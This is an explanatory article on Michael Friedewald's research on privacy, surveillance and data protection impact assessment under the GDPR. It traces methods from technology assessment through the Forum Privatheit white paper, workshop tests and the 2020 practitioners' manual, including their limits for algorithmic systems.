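# Michael Friedewald on privacy and data protection impact assessment under the GDPR

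## Impact assessment before the GDPR, and what Article 35 requires

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is an organisation's study of the risks that a planned use of personal data poses to people, carried out before the processing begins. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has required one for high-risk processing since 25 May 2018. The requirement applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The data subject is the person whose data the controller processes. In German, a DPIA is called a *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung*.

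Michael Friedewald, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI) in Karlsruhe, has worked on methods for such assessments since the early 2010s. He approaches them from technology assessment, a research tradition that studies a technology's consequences for society in advance. He is the first-named author and an editor of a white paper on the DPIA from Forum Privatheit, a German research network on privacy and self-determination. He has done most of his work on the subject with lawyers, consultants and data protection officials.

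### From technology assessment to privacy impact assessment

Friedewald, Bieker and Obersteller (2017), in the Forum Privatheit white paper *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung*, date impact assessment to the 1960s, when technologies became more complex and potentially more harmful to the environment and society. The US Office of Technology Assessment began advising Congress in 1973, and other parliaments, including the German Bundestag, later set up similar bodies. For years, assessments mainly covered large-scale technology such as nuclear power. Friedewald (2017), in the *TATuP* article *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, adds that they began to cover computing in the mid-1980s, at first because of worries about automated factories. Data protection became a central topic only in the 2000s. Studies from that decade called for a compulsory privacy impact assessment (PIA) in computing projects,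 which is done before or during development to examine how a project affects people's privacy.

The PIA comes from English-speaking countries. The idea first appeared in Canada in the 1970s, but the first official recommendations came from the US tax authority in 1996 and the Canadian administration in 1999. Canada and New Zealand published guidance in 2002, the United States in 2004 and Australia in 2006. The British government followed with a handbook in December 2007. Wright (2012), in *The state of the art in privacy impact assessment*, credits the United Kingdom with the first PIA method in Europe. David Wright, a consultant at Trilateral Research in London, co-wrote both of the proposals described below with Friedewald.

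These countries all used the term PIA, but, as Friedewald and colleagues point out, each set its own requirements, and many did not ask for non-technical expertise. In some places a PIA accompanied a project from the start, while in others it was a final check before launch. Few laws required one. Where rules existed, they often bound only public authorities, and hardly any provided for a check by an independent third party. All the variants covered one project's effects on privacy and personal data and left out wider effects on society.

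German law had once gone further. Lower Saxony's 1993 data protection act allowed automated processing only after a comprehensive examination of its effects on data subjects' rights and on the ability of constitutional bodies to function. The 2002 version dropped the part about constitutional bodies, so the examination no longer covered effects on, for example, democratic decision-making. At federal level, a weaker "prior check" of risky processing, based on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, took the place of technology assessment. It covered sensitive data and profiling, with broad exemptions where the data subject had consented or a law required the processing. Controllers carried out the check themselves, usually once the system was ready for use, so it could lead to an objection but hardly to a different design.

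Friedewald and colleagues conclude that technology assessment in German legislation began hopefully but that successive amendments watered it down beyond recognition. Friedewald repeats this conclusion almost word for word in his *TATuP* article. His main complaint there is that if each organisation examines only its own processing, nobody examines the cumulative effects of several technologies on people.

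Before any general duty existed, the European Commission recommended impact assessments for smart electricity meters and for radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which can be scanned at a distance. In March 2010 industry representatives proposed a framework for RFID with four levels of scrutiny, depending on how much personal data an application handled. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, rejected it, mainly because it had no binding rules for identifying privacy risks. The Working Party judged a later template for smart meters more favourably, but attached a warning that applies to every method discussed below. Risk management developed in the security field, where an organisation may decide to accept a risk. Under data protection law, however, a controller must meet its legal obligations in full, whatever the risk analysis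 shows.

### Two proposals that went beyond data protection

Friedewald's first proposal grew out of PRESCIENT, an EU-funded project on privacy and emerging technologies. Its researchers studied five fields: RFID in travel cards and passports, body scanners and drones, newer forms of biometrics, whole-genome sequencing, and human enhancement technologies. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, they distinguished seven types of privacy: privacy of the body, thoughts and feelings, location and space, data and images, behaviour, communication, and association with others. This extended an earlier list of four types by the privacy scholar Roger Clarke. Only the privacy of data and images corresponds roughly to data protection.

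Airport body scanners show why the distinction matters. Encryption, limits on who could view the images and software that replaced them with a generic figure all reduced the data protection problem but did not remove every objection. The scanners could reveal implants or colostomy bags, and compulsory scans burdened the right to travel, particularly for Jewish and Muslim women to whom modesty mattered. An assessment that looked only at data handling would miss much of this. The PRESCIENT researchers therefore wanted assessments to also cover human dignity, discrimination, consent and self-determination, and criticised data protection assessments for often being mere compliance checks.

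Wright (2010), in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, arranged questions for developers and policy-makers around the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, avoidance of harm, beneficence and justice. A separate part covered privacy and data protection. Developers were to consider the questions in consultation with stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in the project. Wright and Friedewald (2013), in *Integrating privacy and ethical impact assessments*, began by observing that methods existed for both privacy and ethical impact assessment but that nobody had integrated them.

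Friedewald also contributed to the project's longer framework report, which Venier, Mordini and colleagues (2013) published as *A privacy and ethical impact assessment framework for emerging sciences and technologies*. The researchers used the five case studies to develop scenarios that brought out ethical dilemmas, then used the scenarios to develop the framework. The case studies are good evidence that privacy and ethical problems occur together, but they do not test the integrated method, because they came before it and supplied the problems it had to address.

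The second proposal, a surveillance impact assessment (SIA), is far more detailed. *Developing and testing a surveillance impact assessment methodology* (Wright, Friedewald and Gellert, 2015) describes the method, which was developed in SAPIENT, another EU project, coordinated by Fraunhofer ISI. The project team reviewed PIA methods from eight countries and held three workshops, on security in public spaces, border control, and business practices such as personalised advertising. Police, industry, data protection authorities, academics and civil society organisations took part. Civil society organisations considered the existing legal safeguards weaker than police and public authorities claimed.

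Developers, operators or regulators can carry out a surveillance impact assessment (SIA), which has 20 steps in three phases. In the first phase, the assessors decide whether an SIA is necessary, set terms of reference, describe the scope of the system, check that it complies with the law and identify the stakeholders. The second phase begins with consultation, followed by risk assessment. *A guide to surveillance impact assessment* (Wright, Kroener and colleagues, 2014) explains the terms used. A "primary asset" is anything of value to those affected, such as privacy, dignity or reputation. A "feared event", such as the false accusation of an innocent person, damages a primary asset. It happens when a threat exploits a weakness in a "supporting asset", such as a database or its administrator. The assessors estimate how serious the consequences would be, how many people they would affect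 and how likely they are, and enter each risk on a map that shows which to deal with first. In the third phase, they plan countermeasures and write a report. The organisation records what it has done about the recommendations, publishes the report, submits the SIA to an audit and updates it if necessary.

A surveillance impact assessment (SIA) should consider social, economic, political, legal and ethical effects as well as effects on privacy. The 2014 guide by Wright and colleagues treats the SIA as including both a privacy impact assessment (PIA) and an ethical impact assessment, so an organisation need not do either separately. In that sense it puts the integration of 2013 into practice. The proposal also includes political demands. Operators should use surveillance only where no more cost-effective alternative exists, counting social and political costs, and a parliament or regulator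 should have to approve mass surveillance systems before use.

Consultation is meant to bring in stakeholders from outside the organisation, because they may see risks that the project manager has missed. Wright and colleagues add that an organisation that has consulted people can expect less criticism from them, and perhaps less liability if something goes wrong. These further reasons may persuade a manager to consult, but they are also reasons to consult only for show, and the method has little to prevent that apart from publication and the audit.

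The tests produced modest evidence. The team offered 140 companies a free case study and received three replies. Wright and colleagues describe tests on four surveillance projects but do not explain how these relate to the three replies, and they report general lessons instead of results for each case. Participants wanted a simpler process. They hesitated over the risk map, and most preferred an open discussion of risks and remedies to estimates of likelihood and severity. Even a short e-mail from an outside stakeholder proved useful, and discussions of risk made little progress without a clear account of the information flows.

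The team concluded that the full process did not suit small companies or research projects, so it condensed the 41-page guide into a 10-page version for them and kept the long one for larger systems. The British data protection authority similarly replaced an 84-page PIA handbook with a shorter code in 2014 after complaints about its length. The SAPIENT tests in effect measured whether organisations would tolerate the method. They did not establish whether an SIA finds more risks than a PIA, or whether the surveillance systems turned out less harmful.

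### What was wrong with the British and French models

By the time the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two authorities had general-purpose PIA methods that controllers could use. The white paper examines both.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued its code of practice for privacy impact assessments (PIAs) in 2014. An organisation first asks whether it needs a PIA, then describes how data flow through the project from collection to deletion, identifies the risks and looks for solutions. It records the results and builds them into the project plan, consulting colleagues and outsiders throughout. Friedewald and colleagues find the code markedly vague on the decisive step of assessing the risks. For this step, the code provides a set of data protection principles and a list of screening questions, and otherwise notes that the approach can differ from case to case.

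In the white paper, they also object that the ICO let organisations weigh the benefit of a protective measure against its cost, a trade-off they believe conflicts with the GDPR. That seems too strong, because the ICO also insisted on full legal compliance before a project went ahead, and Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR require controllers to take the cost of implementation into account when they choose measures. The objection holds where an organisation uses cost as a reason to fall short of what the law requires.

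France's authority, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL), published a more exact procedure in 2015. The controller describes the processing and its context, reviews existing and planned safeguards, and rates each risk by severity and likelihood. If the result is satisfactory, the controller adopts an action plan; otherwise it repeats the earlier steps. Friedewald and colleagues expected this model to meet the GDPR's requirements on content without difficulty, whereas the British code met them only in part. However, they had doubts about the model because the CNIL had drawn on EBIOS, a risk management standard from the French defence ministry that is related to the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security standards. Such procedures have the advantage of being familiar to many organisations, but they were not designed to assess consequences for civil rights.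 They also require figures for the probability and extent of harm. According to the white paper, this is scarcely feasible in practice, least of all when data subjects take part, and tends to produce unreliable results.

The criticism of the French model also applies to Friedewald's earlier work on the SIA, which drew on EBIOS and an earlier version of the CNIL's method. The risk map was the part of the SIA that test participants liked least.

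### Articles 35 and 36

The GDPR turned impact assessment from a mostly voluntary practice into an obligation backed by fines. It also replaced an older obligation for controllers to notify the authorities of their processing in general. That requirement caused much paperwork and had not demonstrably improved data protection. Controllers now assess critical processing themselves and involve the authority only if a high risk remains.

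Article 35(1) requires a DPIA where processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, in view of its nature, scope, context and purposes, and particularly where it uses new technologies. Paragraph 3 lists three cases in which this applies:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people's personal aspects by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
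- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, or of data on criminal convictions and offences;
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

The list is not exhaustive. Supervisory authorities can name further types of processing that need a DPIA and types that do not. This left much open to interpretation, and the Article 29 Working Party drew up ten criteria for high risk in the first version of its guidelines. Friedewald reports that in early 2017 the CNIL still expected few cases to need a DPIA, while the authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where several of his white paper co-authors worked, expected DPIAs to be needed very often. He also notes that controllers cannot seriously conclude that no high risk exists without some assessment of the consequences, which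 they have to document.

Under paragraph 7 a DPIA must contain at least:

1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including, where relevant, the legitimate interests that the controller pursues;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects;
4. the measures planned to address the risks, with the safeguards and procedures that protect the data and demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

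The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer if it has one. Under paragraph 9, the controller must also, "where appropriate", seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, subject to the protection of commercial or public interests. This is much weaker than the stakeholder consultation of the SIA. Friedewald expected extensive participation by outsiders to remain the exception. Companies have trade secrets to protect and dislike showing unfinished products to critics, and a careful assessment often requires specialist knowledge that lay people lack. He wanted controllers to involve at least the works council and the staff who deal directly with data subjects, such as sales and service departments.

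A DPIA continues after processing starts, and Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes. The risk may change because of a new component or a new context of use, and the Working Party also counted changes in the organisation or in society. Because a controller can notice such changes only if it keeps monitoring for them, Friedewald and colleagues recommend making the DPIA part of a data protection management system. Processing that began before the GDPR can also require a DPIA, especially if the processing or its risks have changed since.

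Under Article 36, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins if the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the measures planned to reduce it. Otherwise the assessment is left largely to the controller, as the old German prior check was. Friedewald saw a central conflict of interest in this, because the organisation has to judge the risks from the data subjects' point of view but may itself want to exploit their data.

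The GDPR thus specifies when a controller needs a DPIA and what the result must contain, but largely leaves open how to carry one out and which criteria to use in judging the risk. Friedewald found the available methods unsatisfactory. In his view, a checklist of the kind used for the prior check is easy to fill in but rarely does justice to complex systems and does not make controllers think hard about the dangers. Risk management modelled on ISO 31000, the general international standard that he saw behind the CNIL's approach, is too demanding for many small companies, freelancers and public bodies. He also argued, as a matter of principle, that the likelihood and severity of risks alone must not determine how much protection people need where fundamental rights are at stake, although Article 24 requires controllers to consider both when they choose their measures.

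## The Forum Privatheit white paper and its method, 2016–2017

Friedewald and his co-authors set out their own process for a DPIA in the Forum Privatheit white paper, which first appeared in 2016 and reached its third edition in November 2017. Friedewald wrote the 2016 version with Maxi Nebel of the University of Kassel and Hannah Obersteller, Felix Bieker and Martin Rost of the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein. Nicholas Martin of Fraunhofer ISI and Marit Hansen of the Schleswig-Holstein authority joined them for the third edition. Friedewald also wrote a conference paper with Bieker, Hansen, Obersteller and Rost for the Annual Privacy Forum in Frankfurt in September 2016. *A process for data protection impact assessment* (Bieker, Friedewald and colleagues, 2016) proposed a process that would give fundamental rights the attention the GDPR requires and that controllers could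 adapt to their needs.

Before the third edition, the German data protection authorities tested the process in a simulation exercise on a fictional "pay as you drive" scheme, a kind of car insurance in which the premium depends on how the customer drives. The third edition revised the process, partly in response to this exercise. A simulation can show whether the steps fit together and whether people can follow them, but not whether the process finds the risks of a real system, because an invented insurer has no customers whose experience could confirm or contradict the findings.

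### Organisations as potential attackers

Friedewald and colleagues treat every organisation as a potential attacker on people's rights because organisations have more power than the individuals whose data they collect. Organisations set the terms of collection, and individuals can usually only accept those terms or do without the service. In the white paper, "attacker" means anyone who violates the goals of data protection, deliberately or not. This includes staff who operate a system exactly as intended, whereas in information security the word typically refers to an outsider or a dishonest employee.

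The legal basis for this view is Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. Friedewald and his co-authors argue that any processing of personal data by an organisation interferes with this right, even if a law permits it. The interference may be justified, but the controller has to show that it is no greater than necessary. The insurer in the simulation, for example, could not rule out a risk to its customers merely because it followed the rules. A correctly calculated premium might still penalise someone who has to drive at night for work.

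Ordinary risk management deals with risks to the organisation, which may accept some of them depending on its budget and its managers' willingness to take risks. Harms that are rare, small or limited to a few people therefore often count as acceptable. In data protection, a controller cannot disregard a harm just because it affects only a few people or because preventing it would strain the budget.

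In the 2016 edition, Friedewald and colleagues wrote that data protection aims to avoid or remove every impairment of people's rights, unless a law or the person's consent allows it. In the third edition, the aim is to reduce each impairment as far as possible. This fits better with their premise that all processing interferes with rights, since an organisation could then avoid interference only by processing no data. They present their process as a bridge between the GDPR's risk-based approach, which they do not reject, and the protection of fundamental rights.

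### Preparation

The process has four phases: preparation, execution, implementation and review. It begins with a threshold test of whether a DPIA is necessary. The controller first consults the supervisory authority's list of processing operations that require one, then the three cases named in Article 35. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which by then contained nine criteria for high risk, help with interpretation. The criteria include scoring, combining data sets from different sources, and data about vulnerable people, such as employees, patients and asylum seekers. The more criteria an operation meets, the more likely it is to pose a high risk, but meeting one can be enough. Friedewald and colleagues add that risk probably also rises with the number of organisations that can access the data and the number of technical components and interfaces.

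If neither the list nor the three cases apply, the controller must still consider whether the particular operation could pose a high risk. If in doubt, it should carry out a DPIA. The white paper opposes general exemptions for whole sectors or types of processing. It also urges member states not to exempt controllers merely because parliament assessed the effects when it passed the law on which the processing is based, since the same law can lead to quite different systems in practice.

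Management is responsible for the DPIA but may delegate the work to employees or an outside firm. The team needs technical, legal and business knowledge, and enough independence to criticise the project. It should also include, and ideally be led by, the people responsible for developing or introducing the system, because otherwise its findings may not lead to changes. This conflicts with the need for independence, and the authors ask only for a balance.

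The team then describes the processing, starting with its purpose and then covering the data and their formats, the IT systems and their interfaces, and the processes and people's roles in them. A data flow diagram helps show what passes between the components. Next, the team considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If several designs would achieve the purpose, the controller must choose the one that needs the least data, so the project may change before the risk analysis begins.

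Next, the team identifies everyone who can influence the processing or may be affected by it: employees, service providers, data subjects, and third parties who learn of the data accidentally or, like the security services, intentionally. Employees are considered both as potential attackers acting for the organisation and as people whose own data the system may process. The team records each group's role, interests and legal relationship to the others.

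The preparation phase also includes consulting the people affected. Finally, the team identifies a legal basis for each processing operation, including those that involve data about people who have neither signed a contract nor consented, such as relatives who share a device with the customer. The controller then confirms the documented results as binding for the rest of the assessment.

### Protection goals

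In the execution phase, the team assesses the processing against the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM), the German data protection authorities' method for turning legal duties into goals and technical or organisational measures. *SDM Methodology V1.0* sets out generic measures for each goal. The Article 29 Working Party recommended the model as a framework for DPIAs. Rost had helped write the SDM, so the white paper's support for it is not independent.

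The model has six protection goals, with data minimisation as the underlying goal. Availability, integrity and confidentiality come from information security, while unlinkability, transparency and intervenability are specific to data protection.

| Goal | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The organisation processes only the data it needs for the purpose | Delete data as soon as the purpose no longer requires them |
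| Availability | Authorised people can obtain and use the data in time | Keep duplicate data and systems |
| Integrity | Systems work as specified, and data are intact, complete and up to date | Compare checksums to detect altered data |
| Confidentiality | Nobody can read the data without authorisation | Encrypt the data |
| Unlinkability | Nobody combines data from areas that should stay separate or uses them for another purpose | Replace names with pseudonyms |
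| Transparency | Data subjects can find out how and under what conditions the organisation processes their data | Document the processing and log system activity |
| Intervenability | Data subjects can exercise control, for example by having data corrected or deleted | Provide a single point of contact for such requests |

The goals can conflict. In the 2016 edition, Friedewald and colleagues give the example of highly confidential data, which an organisation protects by restricting who may enter a room or use a system, but these restrictions also make the data less available. The team has to decide which goal matters more in each case. The goals also do not cover every legal rule, so the controller must check details such as retention periods and declarations of consent separately.

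For each goal, the team considers who might violate it. The white paper lists state bodies, companies, health care providers and research institutions as standard candidates. Within these groups it names employers, insurers, credit agencies and universities, as well as supervisory authorities that let others break the rules by failing to act. The team also has to consider whether the organisation might extend the purpose of the processing, and which other organisations might want the data once they exist.

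### Protection need

The team then rates the processing's interference with people's rights as light, medium or serious, a scale taken from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The relevant rights are mainly privacy and data protection, but they also include freedom of expression and protection against discrimination. From this rating, the team derives the protection need, a grade for how much protection people need against the processing.

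The three grades come from the German Federal Office for Information Security, but Friedewald and colleagues changed the criteria:

- Normal protection need applies to any processing of personal data that has no feature likely to make the interference more serious.
- High protection need applies to special categories of data, such as health data. It also applies if people depend on the organisation's decisions or services and either face considerable consequences or have no effective way to intervene or protect themselves. The lack of a realistic chance of going to court counts here.
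- Very high protection need applies if the criteria for high need are met and people's existence also depends directly on the organisation, while poor security or an unlawful change of purpose creates further risks that they cannot notice or correct themselves. The white paper associates this grade with danger to life and limb.

There is no "low" grade, because the authors hold that any processing of personal data involves some risk. Their examples of high protection need include genetic data, lifelong identifiers such as a tax number, scoring methods that people cannot understand, and algorithms that may discriminate. Since a controller needs a DPIA only if a high risk is likely, most processing that reaches this step will probably receive at least the high grade. The grades therefore do little to rank the cases, and mainly help determine how strong the protective measures must be.

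Accumulation can raise the grade from normal to high. This may happen when an organisation collects data about a very large number of people, or when one person, such as a system administrator, handles data for several purposes and so encounters the same people in different roles, for instance as employees and as customers. The rule partly addresses Friedewald's complaint that nobody examines cumulative effects, but it covers only data within one assessment, not the combined effect of several companies' systems on the same person.

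### Why the authors reject the risk formula

A common way to calculate the total risk of a system is to multiply the extent of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

Risk = Σ Impact(i) × p(i)

Here Impact(i) is the extent of harm i, and p(i) is the probability that it will occur. Suppose the insurer identifies two risks. Unwanted advertising has an impact of 4 and a probability of 0.5, which gives 2. A false suspicion of fraud has a probability of 0.05. If the assessor sets its impact at 10, the result is 0.5 and advertising appears to be the greater problem. If another assessor sets the impact at 100, the result is 5 and the order is reversed, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between the two values.

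Friedewald and colleagues reject such "pseudo-calculations" because usable figures seldom exist, even in information security, which is also why they doubted the French model. An organisation can often roughly estimate its own financial loss, but it can seldom put a monetary value on an injury to someone's rights. They also note that the English text of recital 90 of the GDPR refers to "likelihood", not mathematical probability. The controller must still consider how likely and how severe each risk is. It does so in a reasoned argument, based on objective criteria, that relates the possible attacks to the protection goals.

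With this approach, a rare but devastating harm to a few people cannot be hidden in a total, and a supervisory authority can challenge a stated reason more easily than a number of unknown origin. The approach also suits the open discussion that most participants in the surveillance impact assessment tests had preferred.

The white paper provides grades for the seriousness of the interference and for the protection need, but no scale for likelihood and no rule for combining the findings into an overall judgement. Two careful assessors may therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts. This matters most at the end of the assessment, when the controller has to decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after the planned measures, is high. If it is, the controller must consult the supervisory authority.

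The authors nevertheless state that their process makes results reproducible and lets customers compare the effects of different products. The common goals, grades and report structure do make it easier to see where two assessments differ. They do not ensure that the assessors would agree, and the white paper presents no trial in which separate teams assessed the same system. The formula would not solve this problem, since its figures would depend on the same judgements. A short scale for likelihood, with each level described, might have made assessments easier to compare without any arithmetic.

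### Measures, release and review

Once the team has assessed the risks, it selects measures to reduce them, explains its choice and names the people responsible for each measure. The SDM's reference measures serve as a guide, but the authors warn against using them as a checklist, because a measure that serves one goal may weaken another. The controller may deal first with the risks whose reduction would benefit people most. It must not accept a risk just because few people are affected, and it has to justify any residual risk.

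The execution phase ends with a report. Friedewald and colleagues recommend that the controller publish it free on its website, if necessary in a shortened version without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The short version must not conceal negative findings. If the residual risk is high, the controller can abandon the project or consult the supervisory authority, which has eight weeks to send written recommendations.

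If the outcome is positive, the implementation phase begins. The organisation puts the measures in place, compares them with the SDM's reference measures and explains any departures. It then tests whether they work, records the results and deals with any new risks the tests reveal. Tests with real personal data before release are allowed only under strict conditions, and a pilot phase already counts as live operation. The controller releases the system only after it has shown that the processing complies with the GDPR as a whole. These steps go beyond the assessment itself, since in the authors' view the report already fulfils Article 35, but without them the planned measures might never be carried out.

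In the review phase, the organisation monitors the risks and checks whether the measures still work. In *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, Friedewald cites the Article 29 Working Party's recommendation to check the results at least every three years, even if no change in the risk has prompted a review. The phase also provides for an independent check, such as by the supervisory authority.

### Three difficulties and the proposed solutions

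The authors rely mainly on that check to address the conflict of interest that arises when an organisation assesses its own processing. The reviewer should establish whether the organisation dealt properly with conflicts of interest, took sufficient account of data subjects, informed the public and introduced the measures. The authors also expect the data protection officer to view the organisation as an outsider would. Friedewald suggests that a successful review could lead to certification or a data protection seal.

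This answer is weaker than the one in the 2016 edition, where Friedewald and colleagues wrote that an independent body should ideally carry out the DPIA itself, in close cooperation with the organisation. They also warned of "marketing" assessments, which define the system so narrowly that they find no problems and then serve to reassure customers and authorities. The third edition still criticises hasty assessments with too narrow a focus, but it no longer calls for an independent assessor. A review after the assessment relies largely on the organisation's own report, so a reviewer may miss a risk that the report omits, and the GDPR does not require such a review.

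Consultation takes time and money, and participants may tire of repeated requests. Technical or legal language favours people who already know the subject, so a few experts can dominate the discussion. The Forum Privatheit white paper recommends focus groups, which many companies already use in product design and marketing, and suggests an experienced outside moderator. Consumer and civil rights organisations can represent people who cannot attend. Management should promise beforehand to use the results, consult before it makes the main decisions, and tell participants the outcome.

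Friedewald wanted controllers to involve at least the works council and the sales and service staff, who are easier to reach. Sales and service staff know many of the complaints, but they work for the organisation and hear little from people who have never contacted it. Friedewald and colleagues say that asking such staff does not count as consultation under Article 35(9). The 2016 edition had gone further and offered a separate participatory procedure for scientific assessments, in which participants discussed which values were at stake, what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would suffer. They could consider fairness, cost and security as well as data protection. The third edition no longer includes this as a separate procedure.

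The remaining difficulty is timing, a problem known in technology assessment as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early in a project, the organisation can still change the design but does not know enough about the system to assess it precisely. Later it knows the details but has already made the basic decisions and can reverse them only at considerable expense. The white paper proposes repeating all or part of the DPIA during the life of the system.

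Repeating the assessment helps with what the team could not know at the start, but it does not make a finished system cheaper to alter. The 2016 edition adds a useful proposal that manufacturers carry out a general assessment of a product during its development, and that each controller build on it with a specific assessment for its own use. At least some of the analysis would then take place while the design is still open. This would depend on the manufacturers' goodwill, however, because Article 35 places the duty on the controller.

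### What remains outside the assessment

In *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, Friedewald criticised the GDPR's focus on individuals, since scholars increasingly regard data protection as important for groups and institutions too. A system might, for example, treat the residents of one district as poor risks without causing any single resident a harm that an assessor would rate as serious. He also wanted assessments to cover further rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and protection against discrimination, as well as social and ethical effects.

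The third edition of the white paper, published later the same year, partly addresses the point about other rights, because the team must consider freedom of expression and discrimination when judging how serious an interference is. But all six protection goals concern data handling, and the process has no comparable standards for judging effects on groups or society, so it is much narrower than the surveillance impact assessment. Friedewald and colleagues acknowledge that any formal procedure also determines what it leaves out. They recommend broader scientific assessments for research and development, even though these would not necessarily satisfy Article 35.

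## Tests, the 2020 manual, and algorithmic and AI systems

Friedewald and his co-authors tested their process on invented cases at a workshop in 2017, and later ran twelve tests on real data processing in companies and public bodies. The invented cases involved automated recognition of people and their behaviour, so they also give a first idea of how well the method works for AI.

### The Ispra workshop

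Felix Bieker, Nicholas Martin, Friedewald and Marit Hansen held the workshop at a summer school in Ispra, Italy, in September 2017. Their account, *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2018), has the same main title as Friedewald's *TATuP* article. After an introduction to the process, the participants split into two groups, which each applied the protection goals to one system.

The first group discussed a police plan to put cameras in all of a country's railway stations. The system would identify passengers using the national identity card database and police files. It would also detect suspicious behaviour, such as looking around a lot, and dangerous behaviour, such as walking unsteadily near the platform edge. The police would keep the data for up to a year. Participants objected to the very broad purpose and saw no reason to store recordings of people who had matched no file and done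 nothing unusual. They feared that the state might later link the system to welfare records to look for benefit fraud. They also pointed out that even an error rate below 1% could mean thousands of misidentifications. At a station with 200,000 passengers a day, a false alarm rate of 0.5% would mean 1,000 false alarms daily.

Human supervision might not catch these errors. Bieker and his co-authors expected security staff to have only a rudimentary understanding of how the system reached its results. These staff often hold junior, insecure jobs, so they have little incentive to contradict the system.

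The second group discussed a supermarket chain with cameras in its advertising screens. The system estimated customers' sex, age and emotional state and recorded what they wore, then chose advertisements and discounts to match. Its operator claimed to collect no personal data, because it encrypted the images and deleted them after about 150 milliseconds. Participants rejected this claim. Neither encryption nor a short storage period determines whether data are personal, and the operator kept the biometric data extracted from the images. The group objected mainly that customers knew nothing about the system and so could not intervene.

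Both groups concluded that the processing could not go ahead. This is weak evidence for the method, since people who knew something about data protection would probably have rejected both systems without it. A borderline case would have been a better test.

The discussions were more useful in exposing difficulties. Participants found it hard to discuss risks before anyone had identified the legal basis and the potential attackers, steps that come earlier in the full process. The first group also raised false matches, bias and discrimination under several protection goals, including integrity, confidentiality and unlinkability. Discrimination does not clearly belong under any of the goals, so a team that works through them one by one could overlook it or count it more than once.

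The white paper had no scale for likelihood, so Bieker and his co-authors proposed sorting both the effect and the likelihood of each harm into categories such as marginal, limited, serious and severe. These words suit the severity of a harm better than its likelihood, and the workshop paper does not define them. Bieker and his co-authors concluded that the evaluation of risks needed further research.

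### Twelve tests in companies and public bodies

A follow-up project led by Fraunhofer ISI turned the Forum Privatheit process into a procedure for everyday use. Friedewald, Schiering and colleagues (2022), in *Data protection impact assessments in practice*, report that the team tested and refined this procedure in twelve trials with start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises, corporations and public bodies. The public bodies included local authorities, according to Fraunhofer ISI's 2020 press release *Practitioners’ manual helps companies and public authorities conduct data protection impact assessments*, which describes the tests only as covering a wide range of real processing operations.

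According to the project article *Datenschutz-Risiken partizipativ identifizieren und analysieren* (2020), the tests concentrated on the preparation and execution phases. They therefore provide evidence mainly on how a team describes the processing and assesses its risks, and much less on whether organisations later put the measures in place or keep the assessment up to date.

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026) report in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* that the tests showed a DPIA could support decision-makers and developers. However, it took considerable resources, and technical, organisational and legal specialists had trouble communicating. A person's role in the company could cause complications, and the findings could conflict with business interests. In 2017 Friedewald had identified this conflict of interest as a central weakness of self-assessment, and the tests suggest that it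 also arises in practice.

Fraunhofer ISI called the tests successful but gave no criterion for success. Friedewald said in the press release that the method had to be feasible for small and large companies and identify risks effectively. Twelve completed trials are reasonable evidence of feasibility, at least with researchers helping. Effectiveness is harder to establish. One way to test it would be to have separate teams assess the same processing with different methods, then compare the risks they find with the problems that later occur.

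### The practitioners' manual

*The Data Protection Impact Assessment According to Article 35 GDPR* (Martin, Friedewald and colleagues, May 2020) is a free manual with step-by-step instructions for the procedure. It keeps the protection goals but has five phases instead of four: initiation, preparation, execution, implementation and continuous review. The new phase, initiation, consists of the threshold test, which the white paper had included in preparation.

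The outline published by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data protection law, shows other changes:

- Before the first phase, the organisation gathers its record of processing activities, which Article 30 of the GDPR requires, identifies the bodies involved and documents the legal basis. The Ispra participants had struggled without a legal basis, and an organisation that cannot find one need not start a DPIA at all.
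- The team considers necessity and proportionality twice, once in this preliminary work and again after it has assessed the residual risk. Only at the later point does it know how serious an interference the measures leave behind.
- During execution, the team uses the protection goals to develop damage scenarios. The manual distinguishes the damage or impairment of rights from the events that lead to it, much as the surveillance impact assessment did with its "feared events".
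- The manual recommends a participatory workshop for the risk assessment.

The workshop is a sensible response to the communication problems because it lets a lawyer ask a developer directly what a system does. But it does not by itself include data subjects, and employees may hesitate to criticise a project in front of the manager responsible for it.

### The coronavirus app and later work on AI

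When Fraunhofer ISI announced the manual, it also mentioned a recent risk assessment of Germany's planned coronavirus app. The English press release is unclear about which method the assessors used. The German version, Forum Privatheit's *Praxishandbuch unterstützt Unternehmen und Behörden bei der Durchführung von Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzungen* (2020), identifies it as the Standard Data Protection Model, which the manual also uses. The assessment is therefore an example of the model in use, not a further test of the manual's procedure. Neither press release names the assessors or gives their findings.

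Friedewald also said in 2020 that the method should identify and evaluate risks effectively even for innovative processing such as AI. This was a design aim; Fraunhofer ISI named no AI system among the tests, and the Ispra systems existed only on paper. The white paper assigns a high protection need to opaque scoring and potentially discriminatory algorithms. That rating requires a controller to protect people more strongly but gives no method for examining a model.

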